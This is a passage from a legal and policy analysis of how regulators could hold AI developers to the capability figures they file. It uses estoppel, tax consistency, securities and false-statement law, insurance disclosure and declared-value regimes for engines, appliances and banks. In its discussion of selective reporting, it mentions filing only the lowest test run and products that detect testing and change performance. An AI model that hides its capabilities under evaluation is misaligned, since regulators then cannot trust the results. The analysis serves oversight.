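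A private company might have a stronger case. A cloud provider might read the 8 in the system card and decide not to monitor the model for hacking. If a customer then used the model to break into a hospital and the hospital sued both companies, the developer might argue that the provider should have known the model was dangerous. The provider could ask the court to reject that argument because it had relied on the developer's figure and lost money. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits under their AI laws, but the provider would be defending itself in an ordinary negligence case.

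Developers may try to use estoppel against the agency by arguing that officials who accepted the 8 for two years can't now call it misleading. They would usually fail. The US Supreme Court has repeated that the government "may not be estopped on the same terms as any other litigant," because an official's conduct would then deprive the public of the law's protection.

### The tax duty of consistency

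A tax authority has to accept most returns as filed, and after a few years it usually loses the power to correct them. The duty of consistency stops a taxpayer from exploiting this by reporting a low value when that saves tax, waiting for the deadline to pass and then claiming that the value was high all along.

Courts trace the duty to *R.H. Stearns Co. v. United States*, a 1934 US Supreme Court case. The company owed $20,757 in tax for 1917. It asked the tax commissioner to delay collection until he had checked its later returns, and to credit any overpayment against the debt. He found an overpayment of $14,928 and credited it. Nearly six years later the company demanded the money back, arguing that the deadline for collecting the 1917 tax had passed before he applied the credit. Justice Cardozo rejected the claim because the company had itself requested the delay. He wrote that some courts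 would call this estoppel and others waiver, but "the label counts for little," since the basic principle is that no one may profit from their own wrong.

The Eighth Circuit's *Beltzer v. United States* (1974), a federal appeals court ruling, gives the duty three elements:

1. The taxpayer made a representation or reported an item in one year.
2. The tax commissioner acquiesced in it or relied on it for that year.
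3. The taxpayer wants to change it in a later year, after the deadline for correcting the first year has passed.

William Beltzer inherited shares from his father in 1959. He and the other executors reported values that put his portion at $59,713, and the estate paid tax on those values. The deadline for reassessing the estate passed in 1963. In 1966 he sold the shares for $140,000, which left him with a taxable gain of about $80,000. He then argued that they had really been worth $118,020 when he inherited them, which would have cut the gain to about $22,000. If the estate had reported such higher values, the heirs would have owed about $58,000 more in estate tax. Beltzer said that he had innocently relied on his brother, who had handled the return, but the court held him to the lower value.

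This rule demands much less than judicial estoppel. The authority doesn't need a hearing, a ruling or proof of bad faith, and its acquiescence is enough. In *Hollen v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2002), the Eighth Circuit applied it to a dentist and his wife whose partnership had claimed tax deductions as the owner of a farm. The transfer of the farm to the partnership had been legally invalid, and the couple tried to use this to reduce their tax when they sold the farm. They lost, although the tax authority had audited the partnership without questioning who owned the farm.

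The court in *Beltzer* also avoided a valuation problem that resembles the dispute over test budgets. Beltzer's accountant had estimated that shares in one of the companies were worth anywhere from $82.90 to $454.67 each, depending on the accounting method. The court did not have to choose a method because it could use the value on the return. A court that applied the rule to AI would likewise not have to decide how many tokens a fair hacking test requires.

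The duty of consistency would help an AI agency only where a low figure later works against the developer, as Beltzer's low valuation did. Suppose a regulator requires a full safety review whenever a new version completes at least 10 more tasks than the last filed score. The developer files a score of 8 for its first version. Three years later, when the state can no longer sue over that filing, a new version completes 32 tasks under the same conditions. The increase is $32 - 8 = 24$, so the developer must do the review. It then produces old logs showing that the first version had completed 30 tasks, which would make the increase only 2. The duty would hold the developer to 8, so it would still have to do the review.

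The agency should stay free to prove that the first version was more capable than the developer reported. Only the developer would benefit from a rule that made everyone treat a dangerous model as an 8 because the developer had reported it as one.

Tax courts also allow some exceptions, including for pure mistakes of law. In one case that the Eighth Circuit discussed, a taxpayer's trustee could change position because a revenue agent had received all the facts during the original audit. Under a similar exception, a developer that handed over its complete test logs could later revise its figure more freely. That would reward disclosure, but a developer might send thousands of pages to an agency with two engineers and claim to have disclosed everything. A legislature that adopted the rule would need to say whether an agency "knows" a fact buried in a file. Cardozo's principle is broad enough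 for a court to extend the duty beyond tax, but a statute would be a much safer basis.

### A duty to explain

Courts sometimes let a party maintain two statements that seem to conflict if the party can explain them. Carolyn Cleveland had a stroke in 1994 and obtained federal disability benefits after stating that she was unable to work. She also sued her former employer, claiming that she could have done her job with reasonable help. In *Cleveland v. Policy Management Systems Corp* (1999), the US Supreme Court refused to presume that the benefits claim defeated the lawsuit. The benefits agency used simplified tests to handle more than 2.5 million claims a year, and it did not consider whether an employer could adapt the job. A person's condition could also change. But Cleveland still had to give an explanation that would let a reasonable juror accept both claims.

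Lower courts have applied this test with different results. In *Jimmy Dale Lee v. City of Salem Indiana*, a worker who had claimed benefits said that his disability had been "hammered into" his head and that signing up seemed the only thing to do. The court found this explanation insufficient and threw out the verdict he had won from the jury. In *EEOC v. Stowe-Pharr*, the government's explanation on a worker's behalf was sufficient for her case to continue.

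A developer could probably pass this test by explaining that the 8 came from one attempt with 2.5 million tokens and that its executives were describing a much larger budget. But if it gave that explanation under oath, it would have to reveal the larger test and its result, and the agency would learn about the 30 without running any tests itself. For an agency short of engineers, that could be more useful than a ruling that the developer is bound by the 8.

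A developer would find it easier to explain contradicting an earlier rating than an earlier score. The US Supreme Court distinguished plain factual contradictions, such as whether a traffic light was red or green, from statements that contain a legal conclusion, such as "I am disabled" under a particular law. A rating below "Critical" resembles the second kind because it depends on how a framework defines the tier, while a score under fixed conditions is close to the first. The Court left the rules for factual contradictions unchanged, but noted that lower courts almost always refuse to let people contradict their own sworn statements without explaining the contradiction.

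The *Cleveland* rule applies within a lawsuit, so an agency could not use it just because it noticed two conflicting documents. New York's new AI office can write rules, so it might be able to fill that gap. It could require developers to explain any public capability claim that appears to exceed a filed figure, and require a senior officer to swear to the explanation.

### Patent examiners and the drug agency

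Patent law holds applicants to concessions they make to get a patent. In the US Supreme Court case *Festo Corp. v. Shoketsu Kinzoku Kogyo Kabushiki Co.* (2002), Festo had narrowed its application after an examiner rejected it. The narrowed application specified that the device had a pair of one-way sealing rings and a sleeve made of magnetisable material. A rival then sold a similar device with one two-way ring and a different sleeve. Festo sued under the doctrine of equivalents, which lets a patent cover products that differ slightly from its literal wording.

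A narrowing amendment made to satisfy any requirement of the Patent Act may create an estoppel, according to the holdings quoted by the Fed Circuit Blog. But the Court rejected a complete bar, so a patent owner can still win by showing, for example, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the rival's version at the time of the amendment.

This would be a sensible way to divide responsibility for advances in elicitation. Suppose a developer persuades an agency to give it lighter duties by arguing that its model can complete only 8 tasks. If the model later completes 30, the developer would have to show that the improvement was unforeseeable. It could hardly do so if the improvement came from a larger token budget, given AISI's published results, but it might if someone had invented an entirely new way of steering models. In California, however, officials grant nothing in return for the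 filing, so a court would have no bargain to enforce.

Patent law also deals with companies that tell two agencies different things. Belcher Pharmaceuticals sought Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for an injectable epinephrine formulation and a patent on it. As JD Supra's *Belcher Pharms. LLC v. Hospira, Inc* recounts, Belcher's chief science officer told the FDA that a pH range of 2.8 to 3.3 was "old," then told the patent office that the same range was a "critical" innovation. The examiner allowed the patent only after accepting this argument. Belcher later sued a rival, Hospira, for infringement. In *Belcher Pharmaceuticals, LLC v. Hospira, Inc* (2021), the Federal Circuit agreed that the patent was unenforceable because the officer had withheld material information and intended to deceive.

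An AI developer might likewise tell a safety agency that its new model adds little to existing ones, and tell the patent office that the model is a breakthrough. But the rule in *Belcher* prohibits deception, so the challenger must prove intent as well as inconsistency. The challenge in *Belcher* also depended on a rival with a strong reason to search Belcher's records, and no rival sees the confidential summaries at Cal OES.

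Agencies can do more to check for conflicting statements themselves. Cooley's *Inconsistent Positions at FDA and USPTO Render Patent Unenforceable* (2021) reports that two senior senators asked the patent office after the ruling to act against conflicting statements to federal agencies. In 2022 the office reminded applicants that they may have to review what they have told other agencies, including the FDA. An AI law could similarly require developers to compare their safety filings with their securities filings before submitting either.

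### The European procedure

Many civil-law countries have a broader principle, *venire contra factum proprium*, which forbids people from contradicting their own earlier conduct when others have relied on it. German courts derive it from the Civil Code's duty of good faith. Its standing in EU law is less settled, and the EU's courts have not given it a fixed list of elements like California's.

EU courts have limited how far a company's statements to the European Commission can bind it. In *Knauf Gips v Commission* (2010), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company's acknowledgement of facts during the Commission's procedure could serve as additional evidence but could not restrict the company's right to challenge the Commission's decision in court.

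The EU procedure for contesting systemic risk still comes closest to meeting the conditions for estoppel. A developer argues that its model shouldn't be classified as a systemic risk, the Commission rules on the argument, and the developer avoids costly duties if it wins. If the Commission accepted the figure of 8 and the developer later said that the same model had completed 30 under the same conditions all along, an American court would see a successful first position, a clear benefit and a real contradiction. It might object, though, that the Commission acted as a regulator rather than a neutral tribunal. If the Commission had rejected the argument, the developer would have gained nothing and the case for estoppel would be weak.

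The Commission, however, needs estoppel less than any American agency does. It would want to treat the model as scoring 30, and its powers to classify models and demand test results already let it do that. Its earlier ruling would mainly be useful as a record of which claim persuaded it. The Commission could strengthen that record by stating in each decision which scores, versions and test budgets it relied on.

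### Past filings as evidence

Estoppel only stops a party from making an argument in a case someone has already brought. It doesn't impose a fine or force a developer to add safeguards or withdraw a model. Beltzer lost his refund claim and paid the tax that followed from his own valuation. A developer that faced only this risk would have little to lose by changing its position, since the worst outcome would be being held to its earlier claim.

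If estoppel fails, the developer's earlier statement can still be evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) and section 1220 of California's Evidence Code let a party use its opponent's own statements against that opponent. The statement doesn't have to come from a formal proceeding, and nobody needs to have accepted or relied on it. The developer can dispute or explain the statement, and the judge or jury decides how much it proves.

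If California's attorney general sued over the 8 as a false or misleading statement, the investor presentation would therefore undermine a defence of good faith, because it would suggest that people at the company knew about a much higher result when they filed the lower one. *Belcher* shows that a court may infer deception from such a conflict. There was no direct evidence that the company's officer meant to deceive anyone, JD Supra notes, but the court found that deception was the only reasonable explanation for his change of position.

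That inference was easier because the same man had dealt with both agencies. At an AI developer, safety staff may prepare the filing while the finance team writes the investor presentation, and each group could honestly say that it had never seen the other's number. Requiring one senior officer to approve both documents would make that defence much harder to use.

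## Liability for false and misleading statements under general law

A conflict between two documents helps an agency most if a law penalizes making the false statement. Several American laws do so without mentioning AI, but they protect different audiences. If a developer reports that its model completes 8 of 100 hacking tasks and omits a score of 30 from a larger test, its liability depends heavily on who reads the figure.

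| Law | What the claimant must prove | Audience | State of mind | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal false-statements crime (18 U.S.C. 1001) | A materially false statement, or concealment of a material fact, in a matter within federal jurisdiction | A federal body, which need not have believed it | Knowing and wilful | Federal prosecutors |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, section 5 | A claim or omission likely to mislead consumers on something that affects their choices | Consumers acting reasonably | None | FTC |
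| California Unfair Competition Law | A business practice that is likely to deceive the public, is unfair or breaks another law | Members of the public, in deception cases | None | Attorney general, local prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property |
| Securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | A materially false or misleading statement connected with trading in securities; investors must also prove reliance and a resulting loss | Reasonable investors | Scienter, which in most courts includes recklessness | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors who traded |
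| Securities Act, section 11 | A materially false or misleading statement in the document that registers shares for sale | Reasonable investors | None for the company | Buyers of the shares |

### Lying to a federal agency

The false-statements crime carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to show that an official relied on the statement, only that it could have influenced a decision, which helps an agency that takes most filings on trust. But they must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the speaker knew the statement was false, and the Justice Department accepts that they must also prove the speaker knew making it was unlawful. A compliance officer who reported the figure of 8 without knowing about the figure of 30 would therefore not be guilty of this crime.

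A developer that knew about the score of 30 might still escape liability because the reported score of 8 was literally true. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company had once had one, and did not mention his own. The US Supreme Court held that this was not perjury, because the answer was true and the lawyer should have asked again. Many courts apply the same reasoning to charges of making false statements to agencies. Prosecutors can charge concealment instead, but courts generally require them to show that the speaker had a duty to disclose the missing fact. A regulator could create that duty by asking on the filing form for the highest score the developer has ever obtained, by any method and at any budget.

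Most AI filings go to state offices. The federal crime of making false statements ordinarily does not cover a false summary sent to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), because the filing is outside federal jurisdiction. It would cover the same false claim in a prospectus or in papers given to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

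### Deceiving customers

The FTC does not have to prove intent, so a sincere claim can be deceptive. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) argues that the agency could enforce safety pledges that seven AI companies made at the White House, including promises to test their models and report their capabilities. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes. It considers the net impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, so it could object to a system card that calls hacking risk low on its first page but discloses in an appendix that the tests used a small token budget.

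The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. This helps an agency with little capacity to check claims, because it can ask what tests support a claim without running its own. If a developer advertised that its model could not mount a serious cyberattack, and its only evidence was the 2.5-million-token test, the FTC could call the claim unsupported without proving it false.

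Deception law covers only claims that matter to consumers' choices. A hospital buying a chatbot may care whether the chatbot leaks patient records, but not whether criminals could use the same model to attack a power company. The law therefore fits claims about a product's safety for its users better than claims about catastrophic risk to everyone else. It also doesn't cover the confidential summaries, which no consumer reads. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking an existing order or rule.

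States have similar powers, and California's law is broader in two respects. A court may count each misleading communication as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $2,500 for each. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. The law also covers any business practice that breaks another law. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that California uses this provision to enforce its training-data law, AB 2013, because AB 2013 has no enforcement provision of its own. The attorney general might also use it against a smaller developer that breaks SB 53's ban on false statements, though a court could object that the legislature chose not to penalize such companies.

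Private plaintiffs have a harder time because they must have lost money or property and, in a deception case, must have relied on the statement. Someone whose bank account was emptied by a model-assisted hacker probably never read the system card and so did not rely on it.

### Misleading investors

Weiner (2026), in *Inflated AI claims are under fire*, counts 51 AI-related securities class actions in five years, most of which included allegations that a company overstated its AI capabilities. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 such class actions in 2025, up from about 7 in 2023. The SEC also charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, in 2024 with promoting AI abilities they could not substantiate.

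A safety agency worries more about understatement, which hurts investors only when the hidden danger materialises. If criminals used the model in a major attack and the share price fell, shareholders could argue that reporting the 8 had misled them about the risk. Rule 10b-5 prohibits half-truths but, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), not pure silence. Reporting the 8 without the 30 may be a half-truth.

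Shareholders would have to allege facts that strongly suggest scienter before they could demand internal documents. Under section 11 they would not have to prove scienter, but the misleading statement would have to be in the registration statement. Federal law protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but not forecasts in an initial public offering.

### Is a risk rating a fact or an opinion?

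Suppose a developer states, "Our model does not reach the high-risk threshold." If its framework defines the threshold as completing 20 of 100 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per task, this is a statement of fact, and it is false if the model completes 30 under those conditions. The statement is a judgment if the threshold depends on whether the model can attack "many" hardened systems, and courts often treat a judgment as an opinion even when the speaker doesn't add "we believe".

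The leading case on opinions is the US Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, said in a document used to sell its shares that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued under section 11. The funds claimed that Omnicare had been wrong and had left out important facts, but not that it had been insincere. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

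An opinion can still create liability in other ways. It is false if the speaker doesn't hold it, as when the safety team has already concluded that the model is over the threshold. It can also contain a false statement of fact, as when the developer writes that it believes the model is below the threshold "because it never completed more than 8 tasks" despite a run in which it completed 30.

The US Supreme Court's most useful rule for AI ratings is that an opinion can mislead by what it leaves out. Readers of a formal filing assume that an opinion rests on some inquiry and fairly matches what the company knows. The Court gave the example of a company that calls its conduct lawful without consulting a lawyer. A developer that rates its model below the threshold could therefore mislead readers if it never tested the model's hacking ability, or if it omitted a score of 30 recorded in its logs.

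A developer need not report every doubt. In the Court's example, a company may omit that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior colleagues. A developer could likewise leave out one engineer's hunch that the model is more dangerous than its rating, but a completed test showing 30 tasks is much harder to dismiss. Specific claims also imply more investigation. The Court observed that people would expect more of it behind "1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" than behind "enough supply". By the same reasoning, a rating that cites a score implies more testing than a bare "low risk".

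Context can also help the developer. The Court said that readers take account of hedges and industry practice, so a card may not mislead anyone if it clearly states that the test used a small token budget and that nobody tried a larger one. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), a federal appeals court dismissed claims against a drug company that had expressed optimism about approval without disclosing the FDA's concerns over its trial design. The court reasoned that sophisticated investors expected such exchanges with the FDA and that the optimism did not conflict with the concerns. A developer would argue that AI regulators are equally sophisticated and know that scores rise with larger budgets, but regulators still cannot know the result of a test nobody has shown them.

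*Omnicare* interprets a securities law, so courts would have to choose to apply it to safety filings. They have good reason to, because the Court found the same principles in the ordinary law of misrepresentation, especially where the speaker knows things the listener cannot find out. It cited *Smith v. Land and House Property Corp.*, an 1884 English case in which the seller of a hotel called its tenant "most desirable" although he was behind on the rent. The seller knew the tenant's payment history and the buyer did not, so the praise implied that the seller had facts to support it. A regulator reading a developer's rating is in much the same position as the buyer.

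An honest and careful developer could therefore owe shareholders money under section 11 for a misleading rating, even though SB 53 would excuse the rating and it was not a crime.

### Puffery and defined terms

Judges call a claim puffery when it is too vague to be true or false, and they assume that no reasonable person relies on it. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp.* (2019), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by shareholders of a health insurer that had said it had policies for complying with the law. The court considered this statement too generic to be an assurance, even though regulators had found serious failures. Courts would probably treat "We take safety seriously" the same way, and perhaps "our safeguards are robust" too.

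Terms with a fixed definition, such as Cruise's "Level 4 autonomy", don't get this protection. Pao and colleagues warn that words such as "all", "every" and "fully" can also turn a general message into a testable claim. A developer that writes "all our models undergo external testing" is wrong if even one model does not.

AI developers often define their own terms. OpenAI's framework, for example, defines "Critical", which would be an ordinary adjective in a sales brochure. A claim that a model is below Critical is therefore more than puffery, even if assessors could disagree about it. The thresholds that large developers publish under SB 53 should give courts more definitions to use.

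### When only the agency can sue

People hurt by a product sometimes argue that it would never have reached the market if the manufacturer had told the regulator the truth. In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients said that bone screws in their spines had injured them, and that a consultant had obtained FDA clearance by misdescribing the screws' intended use. The US Supreme Court held that federal law blocked these state-law claims. It reasoned that Congress had given the FDA its own powers to punish fraud, and that private suits could interfere with its choices about when to use them. Such suits could also lead applicants to submit large numbers of documents the agency didn't want.

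That reasoning assumes that the agency can detect fraud. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result, would have allowed such suits if the FDA itself had found fraud. Later courts have divided over whether such a finding is required. Michigan law protected drug makers from injury suits unless they had defrauded the FDA. One federal appeals court held that patients could use this exception only if the federal government had already found the fraud, while another let patients prove it themselves. The Supreme Court split four to four in 2008, leaving the question unresolved. Under the stricter approach, if an agency lacked the engineers to discover that a 30 was missing, it would make no finding of fraud, and injured people would then be barred from proving the fraud themselves.

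*Buckman* concerns fraud on federal agencies, so it does not protect false filings with Cal OES. But if Congress creates a federal AI regulator, developers will probably cite *Buckman* when they are sued under state law for lying to that regulator. The current bills would leave stronger state rules in place, but courts have sometimes found an implied conflict with federal law despite a clause that preserves state law. Congress could avoid the dispute by expressly allowing private suits for false filings.

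Without such a provision, a hospital could still sue a developer for negligently releasing a dangerous model, and could use the false filing as evidence, as long as its case did not depend on what the regulator would have done if the filing had been accurate. Investors could still sue under federal securities law, which *Buckman* does not affect.

### Insurance and the duty to disclose

The laws discussed so far mostly punish developers for what they say, but insurance law has long required the party who knows the risk to disclose it. In *Carter v Boehm* (1766), the governor of a British fort in Sumatra had insured it against capture by a foreign enemy. The French took it, and the insurer refused to pay because the governor had not disclosed how weak the fort was or that he feared an attack. Lord Mansfield said that an insurer relies on facts that usually only the insured knows, so failing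 to disclose them voids the policy, even if the omission was a mistake.

The governor still won, because the insurer had signed without asking any questions despite knowing that a governor was insuring his own fort, which suggested that he saw some danger. A developer could make the same argument against a regulator that never asks about larger test budgets.

English law later changed both the duty and the remedy. The Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to make a "fair presentation" of the risk in a reasonably clear and accessible form. Under such a rule, a developer could not hide the 30 in thousands of pages of logs. The business must also search the information available to it, so a developer could not claim ignorance of another team's result. But the Act does not clearly require anyone to create new information, and if a developer had never run the 50-million-token test, a search would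 find no result to disclose.

If the business withheld a fact deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can cancel the policy and keep the premium. For an honest failure the remedy is often proportionate. Where the insurer would have charged more, it pays

$$\text{payment} = \text{claim} \times \frac{\text{premium charged}}{\text{premium with full disclosure}}.$$

A company that paid £1 million for cover that should have cost £4 million would recover a quarter of its loss. California is stricter, since its Insurance Code lets an insurer rescind a policy even for unintentional concealment.

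The remedy works because the insurer can withhold cover. Cal OES grants nothing in return for a summary, so it has nothing to cancel. If a regulator approved models, as the MONITOR Act proposes, it could withdraw an approval it had granted because of the figure of 8 and apply the conditions that a figure of 30 would have required. It would not have to prove fraud. Developers also buy liability insurance, and a developer that showed its insurer only the 8 could lose its cover after an attack. This gives developers a reason to report risk fully to their insurers.

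### The free-speech objection

Developers can also challenge the duty to file on First Amendment grounds. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, and a risk report may require a developer to take a position on how dangerous AI is. The AI developer xAI argued in a brief to the US Supreme Court that compelled speech should typically face strict scrutiny (xAI, 2026). Under that test, the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.

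Commercial speech gets less First Amendment protection. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes two more lenient tests for laws that regulate it. Under *Central Hudson*, a law must directly advance a substantial interest and require no more than necessary. Under *Zauderer*, the state can generally require disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

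xAI's challenge to AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, is an early test. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare models, and nothing in the law suggested that California wanted to influence what the models say. He applied *Central Hudson*, however, and found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning later, though not a likelihood.

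xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judges seemed sceptical of its case at the hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

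A preliminary Ninth Circuit ruling on 9 November about climate disclosure may matter more for risk filings. According to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026), the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it held that the state probably cannot make them publish reports on their climate-related financial risks, because these reports call for subjective, forward-looking judgments on a politically contested issue.

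A hacking score reported with its test conditions resembles the emissions figures because it is a fact about the company's own product. A forecast of catastrophic risk looks more like the climate-risk report. SB 53 requires both kinds of statement. Its supporters could reply that a framework only describes the developer's own policy. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the Ninth Circuit has suggested states may require companies to disclose existing policies. But in that same case, which concerned social media moderation, the court also held that writing beliefs into a company policy does not turn them into commercial speech (extract published by The Volokh Conspiracy).

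Keeping the reports confidential may not solve the problem. The Ninth Circuit has also blocked a California law that required online services to assess risks to children, even though the reports went to the attorney general on request, not to the public.

The broader reply is that the public needs facts that only developers have. The Knight Institute's brief supporting California, summarised in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about the product rather than judgments. A law that required scores, token budgets and numbers of attempts would follow that advice, and courts could more easily tell whether those statements were false.

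The objection is much weaker against laws that punish lying. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, but its main opinion left the government free to punish fraud and false statements to federal officials. If a court struck down the duty to file risk reports, a developer that volunteered a false figure could still be liable under the general laws, but it could avoid most of that liability by publishing nothing.

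## Industries where the declared figure becomes the legal limit

A declared value binds a firm regardless of what it believed when it filed that value. Regulators of engines, appliances and banks already rely on such values.

### Engines

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits pollution from diesel engines in tractors, excavators and other off-road machines. A manufacturer can either meet the general standard or join a credit programme and declare a "family emission limit" for a group of similar engines. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control of Emissions from New and In-Use Nonroad Compression-Ignition Engines* (2004), the declared limit then replaces the general standard in all required testing of those engines.

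Take a manufacturer of 250-kilowatt engines, for which the general standard for nitrogen oxides is 0.40 grams per kilowatt-hour. It would go through three steps:

1. It groups engines that should pollute alike into a family and tests the configuration that injects the most fuel, unless another is likelier to exceed the limit.
2. It adds an allowance for wear over the engine's useful life of 8,000 hours or ten years. If a new engine emits 0.25 grams and wear adds 0.05, the figure that counts is 0.30.
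3. It declares a limit. A limit below the general standard earns credits, which it can sell or use for dirtier engines. A limit above the standard uses up credits, and for most engines of this size it can't exceed 0.80.

The number of credits depends on the gap between the standard and the declared limit, multiplied by the engine's power and useful life. A limit of 0.30 earns

$$(0.40 - 0.30) \times 250 \times 8{,}000 = 200{,}000 \text{ grams},$$

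or 200 kilograms per engine. If the manufacturer declared 0.35 to be safe, it would earn only half as much. It therefore has a reason to declare a number close to what its engines can achieve.

The EPA can test one of the engines itself, and its result then becomes the official one. It can also order an audit of engines from the production line at the manufacturer's expense. For an engine family with annual sales of at least 500, the audit may need from 5 to 60 engines. After 20 engines, for example, the family passes if 8 or fewer have exceeded the limit, fails if 14 or more have, and otherwise undergoes more testing.

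An engine that fails loses its certificate automatically until the manufacturer fixes it, and the EPA may suspend the certificate for the whole engine family. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General labeling provisions* and the sections that follow them allow a civil penalty of up to $44,539 (a 2016 figure) for each engine sold without a valid certificate. None of this requires the EPA to prove intent, but knowingly submitting false information is a separate crime.

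The manufacturer can ask to raise its limit at any time. But the new limit generally doesn't cover engines already sold, and the manufacturer usually has to recalculate its credits for the whole engine family using the higher limit. To lower the limit, it needs test data from production engines.

The rules also allow engines to exceed the declared figure in some cases. Outside the standard laboratory cycle, over a wide range of temperatures and altitudes, an engine may emit up to 1.25 or 1.5 times its declared limit. For carbon dioxide from heavy-duty road engines, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* require the manufacturer to declare a level at or above all its test results, and set the limit for testing individual engines 3% higher than that level.

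### Hyundai and Kia

The EPA used a related rule against Hyundai and Kia. A carmaker may sell only cars that match the description in its application for a certificate. The description includes "road load force", the friction and wind resistance a car must overcome. Laboratories use this figure to set the rollers on which they test emissions, so understating it makes a car look cleaner and more economical than it is.

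In 2012 the EPA ran its own tests on production cars from many manufacturers. Drivers accelerated each car on an outdoor track, then let it coast in neutral while testers measured how quickly it slowed. Some Hyundai and Kia models met more resistance than the companies had reported. According to the EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014), the companies had tested in a temperature range in which their cars coasted farther, prepared the tyres for the best results and picked favourable runs instead of averages. Sometimes they had relied mostly on runs with a tailwind.

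The government alleged a separate violation for each of about 1,181,776 cars because each differed from its description, and it did not need to prove intent to deceive. Hyundai and Kia settled in November 2014, so no court ruled on the allegations. They agreed to pay a $100 million civil penalty, then the largest under the Clean Air Act, and to forfeit 4.75 million emission credits worth more than $200 million. They also had to spend about $50 million on better testing and audits by a team that could not see the original test data. The Department of Justice's *United States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia* reports that the companies had overstated fuel economy by one to six miles per gallon, depending on the vehicle.

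Hyundai's share of the penalty was $56.8 million, according to AFP's *Hyundai, Kia to pay $100 million over fuel economy suit* (2014). The company said it had acted transparently and reimbursed its customers.

The penalty came to about $85 per car. The companies also forfeited credits worth twice as much, which left them with the credit balance that accurate figures would have given them. The case depended on the EPA having a cheap test that it could run on anyone's cars. It also depended on the test conditions, which AI developers could choose just as selectively. A developer that ran its hacking test five times and filed only the lowest score would be doing much the same as a carmaker that kept only the runs with a tailwind.

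### Appliances

Refrigerators sold in the EU carry a label showing their annual energy use and a class from A to G. The supplier works out these values itself and records them in a technical file. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2016* (2019), a national authority checks them by testing one refrigerator. The model passes the energy-use check if the result is no more than 10% above the declared value. Otherwise the authority normally tests three more, whose average must meet the same limit.

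A refrigerator declared to use 100 kilowatt-hours can pass with a result of 110 when authorities test it, but a supplier that measured 110 may not declare 100. Only the authorities may use this tolerance, which exists because equipment differs slightly between laboratories. The European Commission spelled this out after finding that some suppliers had used the tolerances to claim better energy classes.

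The European Commission's *Amendments to Annex V to Delegated Regulation (EU) No 1059/2010* also forbid a label that is more favourable than the supplier's own technical file. A similar AI rule would stop a developer from describing a model as safer in its advertising than in its filing, without anyone having to prove estoppel.

Under another clause, in *Verification procedure for market surveillance purposes*, the authorities treat a model as noncompliant if it detects that it is being tested and changes its performance to get a better result, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

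### Banks

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies have to hold capital against possible losses, and supervisors let some of them calculate the amount with their own models. Because a low estimate of risk saves a bank money, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, has had a system since 1996 for checking the estimates against actual results.

Each trading day, the bank estimates a loss that its actual loss should exceed on only one day in 100. A day with a bigger loss counts as an exception. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, an accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions on average. The supervisor uses the number of exceptions to adjust a multiplier in the formula for the bank's capital.

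The table gives the original multipliers, from the Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, and the current ones, from the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Original multiplier | Current multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber (originally yellow) | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 3.65 | 1.83 |
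| 8 | Amber | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The relative penalties have hardly changed, although the current multipliers are much lower and apply to a different measure of risk. Five exceptions raise the multiplier by about 13% in both versions, and ten raise it by a third. The Committee chose the steps to roughly cancel out the bank's underestimate. Five exceptions in 250 days mean the model covered only 98% of days. If losses follow a normal distribution, the bank's estimate would have to rise by about 14% to cover 99%.

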